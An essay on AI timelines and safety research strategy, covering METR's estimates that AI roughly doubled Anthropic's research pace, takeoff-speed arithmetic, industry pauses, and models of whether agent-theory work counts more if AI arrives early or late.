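Forecasters used to rely heavily on time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an update to the measure, puts the older rate of growth at about 3.3-fold a year and the newer one at about tenfold. The time horizon would grow from a working day to a working year in about 2.4 years at the newer rate and 4.6 years at the older one.

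The post gave a median estimate of three years until AGI, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been getting quick gains by putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their spending, they can't increase that share as fast.

Time horizons have also become harder to interpret. When a model completes nearly all of METR's tasks, METR can give only a lower bound on its horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, add that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace software engineers, or whether any finite one would. Horizons also depend heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research estimates that they are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks,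 and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. Horizons on these two types of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is more than a year and a half of progress even at the tenfold rate.

Forecasters have therefore started to look at how much AI speeds up AI research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. Individual gains also may not make a company's models improve faster, because a researcher who writes code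 in half the time may still have to wait for experiments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the evidence that changed most minds. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

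The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. A burst of hiring or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these couldn't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess was that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

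METR's result is much less certain than a single figure of two suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and current AI is strongest at those. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

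In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that Anthropic's index has more coding tasks than Epoch AI's, whose higher scores depend more on mathematics. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because coding is more likely to start a feedback loop in AI research. There are also signs of acceleration outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

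Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from speeding up. Its earlier statements understated its progress, although a company about to sell shares to the public might like to appear far ahead. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR had already criticised Anthropic's analysis in May, when it concluded that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026).

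### From a doubling to a date

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas to try | July or September 2027 |
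| Extend the trend in how much AI speeds up research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods start from data about one company. The full model also gives the most extreme date, and its recent forecast of AI speed-up was badly wrong. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why it was wrong. Discarding the runs that failed to predict the speed-up leaves those that happened to get it right, but they could be just as wrong about 2027 if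 the model leaves out something important.

The simple trends are easier to believe, and they still give dates within two years. But they assume that AI will get better at choosing research directions as steadily as it has got better at tasks with clear answers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, noting that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If those contributions are much harder for AI than the rest of the work, the trends will give dates that are too early.

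### The evidence for a longer wait

Erdil's case is mostly economic. He estimated that jobs people can do remotely pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked how long the AI industry would take to reach that size. If Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its recent rate, its revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. In his preferred projection, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings then take about 26 years instead of seven.

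He makes a similar argument about computing power. He assumes that AI will at first need about as much computing power as human brains do for the same work. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had less than a thousandth of the computing power he attributes to all human brains. He also invokes Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. AI does arithmetic far faster than people, but its advantage shrinks on long, messy tasks that involve several kinds of information.

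These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon do all remote work, but weaker reasons to expect a long wait for automated AI research, because AI companies employ a tiny share of the world's remote workers and could give automated researchers priority on their chips. Erdil responds that a researcher's job is too messy to automate much earlier than other jobs. METR's findings somewhat weaken this argument, since they suggest that AI can greatly speed up research while people still do the messiest parts. But his forecast was about full automation, which nobody has achieved.

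The expert panel's median of 2050 has a different weakness: forecasters like its members have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

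That is a good reason to make the panel's date earlier, but 18 months of benchmark results give little evidence about whether the last few obstacles will take two years or twenty. Kokotajlo's group predicted progress that was too fast over part of the same period.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who have both worked on agent theory, debated these obstacles in 2025. At different points in the debate, Demski gave probabilities of 30%, 50% and 60% for AI arriving soon. By his account, Benson-Tilsen's own probability for the end of 2030 was 1% or less. Benson-Tilsen said he would want to argue with anyone who put it at around 25%, and that even 10% probably leads people to choose bad strategies.

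Much of their disagreement was about whether language models can think originally. Benson-Tilsen doubted that they can, and didn't think better performance at ordinary jobs would show otherwise. He expected that with more training, AI would be able to manage vending machines and deal with customers fairly soon, but he didn't think this would mean that an AI capable of killing everyone was close.

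One commenter agreed that confidence in short timelines was unjustified, but thought the better argument was that AI was bad at getting things done. He pointed out that models ran a vending machine business terribly and struggled to finish a children's video game. Others replied that developers had barely begun to train models for such tasks. The commenter said he would put at least 75% on the short-timelines view if models could do realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours. Since then, AI agents have completed software projects that would take people months, at least where the results are easy to check. His argument was reasonable in 2025, but most of the evidence for it no longer holds.

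Benson-Tilsen's position is much harder to refute. Faster progress on checkable tasks doesn't show that AI can come up with the ideas that people still provide, and METR found that AI still mainly assists people in Anthropic's research. Yet his 1% requires near-certainty that no AI developed by 2030 will come up with such ideas, and that nobody will make up for their absence by running enormous numbers of ordinary experiments. Few people could justify that much confidence when informed researchers disagree.

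Late arrival therefore remains a real possibility, but a large share of the probability now falls before a ten-year theory programme started today could finish. The rest is spread over a long period. One reader of Erdil's argument expected the rapid growth in AI computing power to end between 2027 and 2033, because chip makers can switch production to AI only once, and thought that after this slowdown AGI would be less likely to arrive soon. If so, AI that doesn't arrive by about 2033 may not arrive for a long time, and a twenty-year programme would be nearly as likely to finish in time as a ten-year one.

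### Whether takeoff would be slow

Late arrival and slow takeoff tend to go together partly because AI companies can't keep increasing their spending at the current rate. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that computing power and human labour will grow more slowly in later years, which spreads out the later part of its forecast of arrival dates. Slow growth in computing power would also slow takeoff, because automated researchers still need chips for their experiments.

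The group's own forecasts show the same pattern. The December 2025 edition of its model put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026). That edition allowed for power shortages, data centre construction delays and limits on chip production. In the November 2026 forecast, the superhuman researcher and the AI that beats top experts at nearly everything could both arrive in 2027.

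Late AI could still take off very fast if it is late because researchers lack some crucial idea. Computing power will keep accumulating while they look for it, so someone who finds the idea in 2045 could run it at once on far more chips than exist today. This is a problem for agent theory, which looks best relative to other research when AI needs a new design. Theorists would have many years to prepare, but perhaps only weeks to test their theory on the new systems.

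Takeoff speed depends mainly on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Suppose every doubling in the quality of AI software takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, and AI does research twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling then takes 1.4 / 2, or 0.7, times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, four doublings take about 15 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

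Now suppose that, because chips for experiments are scarce, twice as many AI researchers get only 1.25 times as much done. Each doubling then takes 1.12 times as long as the last (1.4 / 1.25), so progress gradually slows, and four doublings take about 29 months. An AI company could therefore fully automate its research staff in 2027 and still have a takeoff that lasts years. In a July 2026 piece for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal model of whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

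Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, within the following decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI computing power no more than doubled. He thought software research would run short of computing power and data long before reaching that speed. METR's doubling is far below tenfold, so it doesn't contradict him. By itself, a constant doubling would only fit ten years of progress into five.

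But the speed-up may still be growing. Lifland and colleagues considered a scenario in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. AI's contribution would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, and another six months of the same proportional growth would make progress about 3.5 times as fast as it used to be. If the May figure had been 1.4 instead, the result would be only about 2.2 times. Nobody knows the May figure well enough to choose between these, so the data can't yet show whether a takeoff has started or the gain happened only once.

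METR saw no major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Google also seems to expect more acceleration. According to therandomarchivist in *2027*, a personal newsletter, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already improving the company's training and that he expected this to increase over the following year.

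An early but slow takeoff is therefore plausible, though the evidence supports it less than it did in the summer. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A theorist who was counting on several years to experiment on increasingly agent-like systems should now give more weight to having one year or less.

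### Whether a pause can buy time

The AI Futures Project based its dates on the assumption that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work during 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

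The pauses had no obvious effect on the pace of research at Anthropic. The company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR based its conclusion that progress had doubled partly on these models. The pauses show that a company will sometimes stop a project when it is worried enough, but not that it would stop improving its models for years or that its competitors would wait. If one leading company stops for a month and the others carry on, transformative AI is delayed by at most a month, and probably by less.

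If AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, a ten-year theory programme would need governments to halt AI development for about eight years. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause together until countries can reach an international agreement, and that pause would be the beginning of such a halt. But a much shorter slowdown could also help theorists. If a takeoff would take 18 months at full speed, holding every company to a third of that speed would stretch it to four and a half years. That could be enough time for several rounds of testing and revision, provided outsiders could see what was happening inside the companies and no government let its own companies race ahead.

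## Whether work counts for more if AI arrives early or late

A funder who knew exactly how likely late arrival was would still have to ask whether an extra year of work does more good if AI arrives early or late. If work did ten times as much good under early arrival, a 10% chance of early arrival would deserve slightly more attention than a 90% chance of late arrival. Multiplier puts leverage nine times as high before 2029 as after 2036, but Levin adapted those figures from a survey about something else. Two other attempts at the comparison are more careful, one focusing on diminishing returns and the other on how much the future would be worth if people avoided disaster.

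### Diminishing returns

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared two cases. In case S ("soon"), people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI by 2035. In case L ("later"), this happens between 2035 and 2085. He left out later dates because current work would probably matter less then.

In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumes that solving a problem takes a fixed amount of work, D, and that anything less achieves nothing. For some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing a concrete description of human values, nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. He therefore spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, so D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 units of work as between 100 and 1,000.

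If the smallest plausible value of D is x and the largest is y, the chance that a total of r units solves the problem is ln(r/x) / ln(y/x). With x = 10 and y = 100,000, 100 units give a 25% chance of success and 1,000 units give 50%. One extra unit raises the chance by about 1 / (r × ln(y/x)), so it adds a tenth as much when ten times as much work goes into the problem. In this example, it adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 and 0.011 when it is 1,000.

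This is the arithmetic behind Greenblatt's point that one person's work is a smaller part of the total if AI comes later. Cotton-Barratt puts this together with the probabilities in one formula:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

Here v is the value of an extra unit of work aimed at a given case, p is the probability of that case, and r is the total relevant work people will have done by the time they need the solution. The term n is how relevant today's work is compared with work done just before AI arrives, when researchers can see what they are dealing with. The r terms are inverted because a larger total lowers the value of the next unit.

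The ln(y/x) term cancels if people are equally unsure how hard the two problems are. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six powers of ten and the other's only three, the answer would change by only a factor of two.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The table's last row is for a variant of the model in which work today attracts more work later.

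| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early and late arrival | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the deadline | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives an estimate that an extra unit of early work is 3.3 times as valuable as late work, even though the median respondent thought late arrival four or five times as likely.

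The estimates vary too widely for the 3.3 to be reliable. Multiplying the lowest values together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion, and that he would hesitate to take the output at face value.

He also warns that the result depends heavily on the logarithm. Suppose the chance of success rose with the square root of total resources instead. A tenfold difference in resources would then make an extra unit only about 3.2 times as valuable, and the answer would be 1.04, practically a tie. If returns didn't diminish at all, the resource term would drop out and late work would be three times as valuable as early work. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away trash, where the cost is roughly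 proportional to the amount removed. Research on an unsolved problem is not much like that, so it's safe to assume some diminishing returns, but nobody knows how steep they are.

### When work today brings in more work

The formula counts a year of research as only one year of work, but the researcher may also train students or write a paper that draws someone into the field. Cotton-Barratt goes to the opposite extreme in his growth model, where he assumes that total work grows exponentially and that past work drives the growth, so raising the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on.

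If people have done h units so far and the total grows at a rate g, they will have done h × e^(gT) after T years. Raising h by 1% raises this final total by 1%, whatever T is. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 10,000, so it no longer matters how far away the deadline is. What matters is how much people have already done, because one extra unit is a larger percentage of a small total. The formula becomes

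v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

With the median estimates, early work is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as valuable as late work, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable as early work. The same respondents' estimates can therefore favor either early or late work, depending on how much today's work leads to more work later.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere in between. The growth model overstates the value of late work because it assumes the field can grow exponentially for up to 70 years without levelling off. He only weakly favours more early work, and is more confident that the two kinds of work don't differ in value by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one case can easily be worth more than a typical opportunity in the other. He also concludes that people working on the late problem should put much of their effort into attracting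 others to it.

### The same sums with today's probabilities

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely. Few people would now say that about arrival after 2035, which is less than nine years away. The table below illustrates the effect of changing only the probability of early arrival, while keeping the dividing line at 2035 and all the other 2015 medians. For simplicity, it counts every arrival after 2035 as late. The figure for Ord is a straight-line estimate from his published percentiles, and the 60% is the made-up figure from the earlier tables.

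| Chance of arrival before 2035 | p(S)/p(L) | Direct value only | Growth model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% (the 2015 median) | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 37% (Ord) | 0.59 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 60% (the earlier tables) | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.5 |

With these inputs, early work is worth more than late work in the growth model if the chance of early arrival is above 25%. If only the direct value of the work counts, the threshold is just over 6%.

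But the other inputs are eleven years old too, and one of them, the ratio of past work on the two problems, has probably reversed. The median respondent in 2015 thought that people had done three times as much work on the late problem as on the early one. Since then, most safety researchers have turned to the early problem, studying large neural networks like today's. Suppose people have now done five times as much work on the early problem as on the late one. Then h(L)/h(S) falls from 3 to 0.2. With a 60% chance of early arrival, the growth model now values early work at 0.3 times late work, so late work is more than three times as valuable even though late arrival is less likely.

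This isn't enough to favor late work if only its direct value counts. With a 60% chance of early arrival and the 2015 figure for relevance, late work would be worth more than early work only if the total relevant work by a late deadline were less than 44% of the total by an early one. That could happen if a new kind of AI made most of today's research irrelevant, but otherwise a later deadline means a larger total.

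### How many theorists there would be

Cotton-Barratt wrote about AI safety as a whole and didn't discuss how to divide the work between theory and experiments. Applying his model to agent theory requires guessing how many theorist-years will have gone into it by each deadline.

Few people work on agent theory. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the technical AI safety field at the equivalent of 620 full-time workers in 2025. It lists MIRI under agent foundations with ten workers and gives 2024 as the year of closure. Suppose that theorists have done 130 person-years of work so far, that twenty people now work on it full-time, and that today's theory is a tenth as relevant if AI arrives early as it is if AI arrives late, in line with Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten. The table uses the end of 2034 as the early deadline and the end of 2046 as the late one, with a 60% chance of early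 arrival.

| Growth in the number of theorists | Theorist-years by 2034 | Theorist-years by 2046 | r(L)/r(S) | v(S)/v(L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 290 | 530 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| 15% a year | 405 | 2,180 | 5.4 | 0.81 |

If the number of theorists stays the same, the extra work is worth almost four times as much in the late scenario as in the early one, after allowing for the probabilities. If the number grows by 15% a year, the two are nearly equal. The claim that late scenarios will be crowded is a large part of the argument for early work, but it is much weaker for a field that few people enter. A campaign to recruit theorists would gradually make late scenarios crowded in agent theory too.

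An extra theorist also looks more valuable than an extra experimenter. If the number of technical researchers stayed at 620 for eight years, they would do about 5,000 person-years of work. If theory and experiments are separate, equally hard problems, and work on each is equally relevant, a theorist-year in the late case is worth 0.4 / 530 and an experimenter-year in the early case is worth 0.6 / 5,000. The theorist-year is then worth more than six times as much.

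This calculation is weak because it assumes the problems are separate. If a theorist and an experimenter are both trying to make the same AI safe, and either could succeed, their work counts toward the same total, and theory gets no bonus for having few people. Theorists can claim the bonus if they think studying trained models will never teach them what they need to know about agents, but not if they think theory and experiment are two ways to solve the same problem. The calculation also assumes the problems are equally difficult, which is doubtful because critics of MIRI's record think theory may never produce a usable method.

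The assumption of logarithmic returns may also be wrong for theory when the total amount of work is small. In his essay on unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with an unknown part and a routine part that is certain to take 1,000 units of work, so the first 999 units have no chance of finishing it. If a usable theory of agents needs at least 500 theorist-years, theorists will fall short by 2034 in both rows of the table, and an extra year of work in the early case is worth nothing unless somebody else can use the unfinished theory. In the late case, they barely reach the minimum with no growth and pass it comfortably with 15% growth.

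A follow-up essay by Cotton-Barratt turns from single problems to research fields, where people work on many problems at once. This approach may suit theory better, because a proof about counterfactuals can be useful even if nobody solves corrigibility. But the argument for theory as a protection against superintelligence usually requires compatible solutions to several of its problems, so the minimum matters again.

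### Whether theory is a way of growing a field

In the growth model, an extra theorist-year adds proportionally more today because the subject is small. Adding one year to 130 makes the subject 0.8% larger. If the subject grows by 15% a year and stays 0.8% larger than it would otherwise have been, the extra year will have added about 17 theorist-years by 2046.

Nothing like this happened at MIRI, which let its theorists go after about a decade. That suggests the size of the field depends more on whether a few funders believe in it than on how much theorists have done. If so, a year spent proving theorems is mostly direct work, and the figure of 17 is far too high.

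Some of what theorists do fits the growth model better. *Embedded Agency* gave newcomers a list of problems and a vocabulary for discussing them, and a good introduction can draw people into the field for years. A funder who wants the growth effect should ask how a grant would help people who aren't theorists yet, because even a very good technical paper does little for them if only ten people can follow it.

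Growth matters most if AI arrives neither early nor very late. Kokotajlo (2020) suggested in the discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* that very late scenarios might be neglected, as early ones are. If there is an AI winter, people may stop thinking about AI and dismiss those who warned about it as doomsayers, and there could be fewer safety researchers in 2040 than there are now. An extra theorist would then matter a great deal, if she could still find a job.

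Kokotajlo also listed reasons other than crowding to discount late scenarios. A war or some other catastrophe could come first, or society could lose so much of its ability to reason collectively that later work on AI hardly helps. He also expected the centre of AI development to move away from the people he could influence. The agent theorist's position is a little different, because their leverage depends less on when AI arrives than on what kind of AI it is. In the same discussion, a commenter who thought he was much better at new insights than most deep learning researchers said that nearly all his influence lay in scenarios where AI depends on such an insight.

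### What avoiding disaster would be worth

Cotton-Barratt assumes that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill drop this assumption in Forethought's January 2026 note. If people keep control of AI in 2027 but a dictator then seizes power, they have gained less than if they keep control in 2035 and go on to build a good society.

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to do good. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, which is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. Agent theory belongs mainly to the first kind.

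Taylor and MacAskill estimated how good the future would be without a takeover if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that humanity must pass several tests to reach one. Each of the first four rows gives the chance of passing one test if humanity has passed those in the rows above. Taylor's estimate comes first and MacAskill's second.

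| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
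| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The last row is the product of the others. (Taylor's 2045 figures multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but 2045 still comes last.) Both of them rate 2035 highest. A 2027 arrival scores lower mainly because a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and a 2045 arrival mainly because China is more likely to lead by then.

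Taylor's value for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. A researcher who thinks the two dates equally likely should therefore aim at 2027 only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in that case. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this. If AI research is automated in 2027, too few people will already understand the problem, and there will be no time to train more.

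Taylor and MacAskill give funders different advice. They think funders who want to prevent a takeover should aim closer to 2035, and that people who want to improve the future in other ways should tentatively aim at 2045. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, because new organisations take time to build. By 2035 a funder could have started many projects and, if takeoff is slow, could also hire large numbers of AIs as researchers without having to recruit each one.

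The numbers deserve little trust, as Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge. They call some of their inputs "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 highest. Before they started, they thought later arrival would probably lead to a better future. In the first two scenarios, MacAskill's numbers are around a quarter of Taylor's or less, mostly because he is far more doubtful that people with good enough values will have power. Their ratios between dates are closer, but they worked on the same note with the same list of considerations, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

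### What this does to a bet on theory

Taylor and MacAskill don't mention agent theory. Their advice to focus on 2027 is for experienced researchers who can start at once and whose work can reduce the risk by then. An established theorist is experienced and can start at once, but a theorem published next spring probably can't reduce the risk by 2027. If she stays in theory, she is more like the funder they describe, because her work helps only after several years.

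Suppose a theory programme would lower the risk of takeover by 0.1 percentage points if AI research is automated in 2027, by 1 point in 2035 and by 2 points in 2045. These reductions are invented. The last two columns show them multiplied by Taylor's and MacAskill's values, in thousandths.

| Full automation of AI research | Reduction in risk | Taylor | MacAskill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.1 points | 0.2 | 0.04 |
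| 2035 | 1 point | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 2045 | 2 points | 2.8 | 0.9 |

If AI arrives in 2045 rather than 2035, theory reduces the risk twice as much but is hardly more valuable. This weakens the case for a programme that needs twenty years, but barely affects one that needs eight. For anyone relying on these values, it makes sense to look for theorists who could have something usable by the mid-2030s.

The penalty for 2045 depends on a contested view of what makes the future valuable. Someone who mostly wants to keep everyone alive would consider a takeover in 2045 nearly as bad as one in 2035, whichever country is ahead. Giving all three dates the same value would restore theory's two-to-one advantage in 2045.

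The possibility that China will lead AI development also raises a more practical problem. Taylor and MacAskill point out that the safety community has close ties to the companies now in the lead and would probably have less influence over a government project, especially in China. Theory may reach developers there more easily than advice that relies on personal contacts, because anyone can read a theorem. But Western theorists would be poorly placed to persuade those developers to use it.

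### If late AI is safer, or early AI is hopeless

The level of risk can support either of two opposite strategies. Delaney calls one "firefighting", which means working where most of the danger is, and the other "playing to your outs", which means working where success is still possible.

Many people expect AI to be safer if it arrives late. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a guess that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. That would put the risk at 45% in 2027 and 27% in 2045. Taylor and MacAskill also expect less risk later, because more people will have worked on the problem and because takeoff will probably be slower, which gives people time to use weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

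Both arguments fit into one simple model. Let s be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a given scenario, and suppose that a unit of work multiplies the odds, s / (1 − s), by the same factor in every scenario. If it raises the odds by 10%, a 50% chance of success becomes 52.4%, but a 1% chance becomes 1.1%, and a 99% chance becomes 99.1%. The gain from a small amount of work is proportional to s × (1 − s), so work helps most when s is 50%.

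| | Chance of success if AI is early | Chance of success if AI is late | Where work does more good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimist | 5% | 40% | Late, by a factor of 5.1 |
| The 2022 assumptions | 55% | 73% | Early, by a factor of 1.3 |
| Optimist | 70% | 95% | Early, by a factor of 4.4 |

All three think that late arrival is safer. In this model, late work has more leverage if the chances of success under early and late arrival add up to less than 100%, and early work has more if they exceed 100%. With a 60% chance of early arrival, the pessimist should still value late work more than three times as highly as early work, while the optimist should value early work more than six times as highly as late work. Two people can therefore agree about when AI will arrive and that more time makes it safer, yet disagree about which scenario to work on.

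Kokotajlo reasoned similarly about warning shots, smaller accidents that alert people to the danger before a catastrophe. If the chance of success is 1% without them and 10% with them, he probably does more good by planning for a world that has them. Under the odds model, work has about nine times as much leverage in that world. He also compared a world without warning shots to one with a black hole heading for Earth, which people can justifiably ignore because they couldn't do anything about it.

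Agent theorists are often pessimists of this kind, but pessimism about early arrival isn't enough to show that work counts for more if AI arrives late. A theorist who gives humanity a 1% chance if AI arrives in 2028 and the same chance if it arrives in 2045 has no more leverage in the later case. She also needs a reason to think the extra time would help, and if that reason is agent theory itself, she has to answer the critics of the theory's record.

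The late scenarios that suit theory best may also be less safe than late scenarios in general. Taylor and MacAskill note that today's models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, which may make them unusually easy to align. An AI of 2045 that learned entirely by winning strategy games, for example, might not have this advantage. Kokotajlo's discussion included the hopeful possibility that extra years lead to more principled and transparent designs, but also the possibility that developers use enormous computing power to evolve an AI by brute force. A design that nobody understands would leave more risk for theory to remove, so someone optimistic about late arrival in general could still worry about scenarios with such a design.

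There is also a risk of double counting. Late arrival looks more survivable largely because many more people will have worked on safety by then, and those same people make an extra researcher less valuable in Cotton-Barratt's formula. A theorist can't claim both that late AI is survivable because thousands of others will have helped and that hardly anyone else will be working on safety. She could consistently claim that the thousands will be running experiments that reduce the ordinary risks, and that a remaining risk depends on theory and will still have only a few dozen people working on it.

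## How long theory takes, and whether it can be started later

Someone who thinks transformative AI may arrive late may still want to wait before funding theory. If it is twelve years away, a theorist who starts in 2031, five years from now, still has seven years to work, and she will know much more about the systems she has to make safe. Waiting is a mistake only if theory takes longer than the time left, or if the people who could do it have left the field by then.

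Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) sets out the main considerations. The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will matter. In Ord's example, a researcher who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer may then discover that another risk mattered more, that the danger lay in a different part of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

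He gave four reasons to start early:

- Course setting: if people are heading in the wrong direction, a correction does more good the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement: a skill, or a better-run organisation, pays off for longer if it comes earlier.
- Growth: an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some work consists of stages that people must finish one after another, as builders can't start a skyscraper's second storey before the first.

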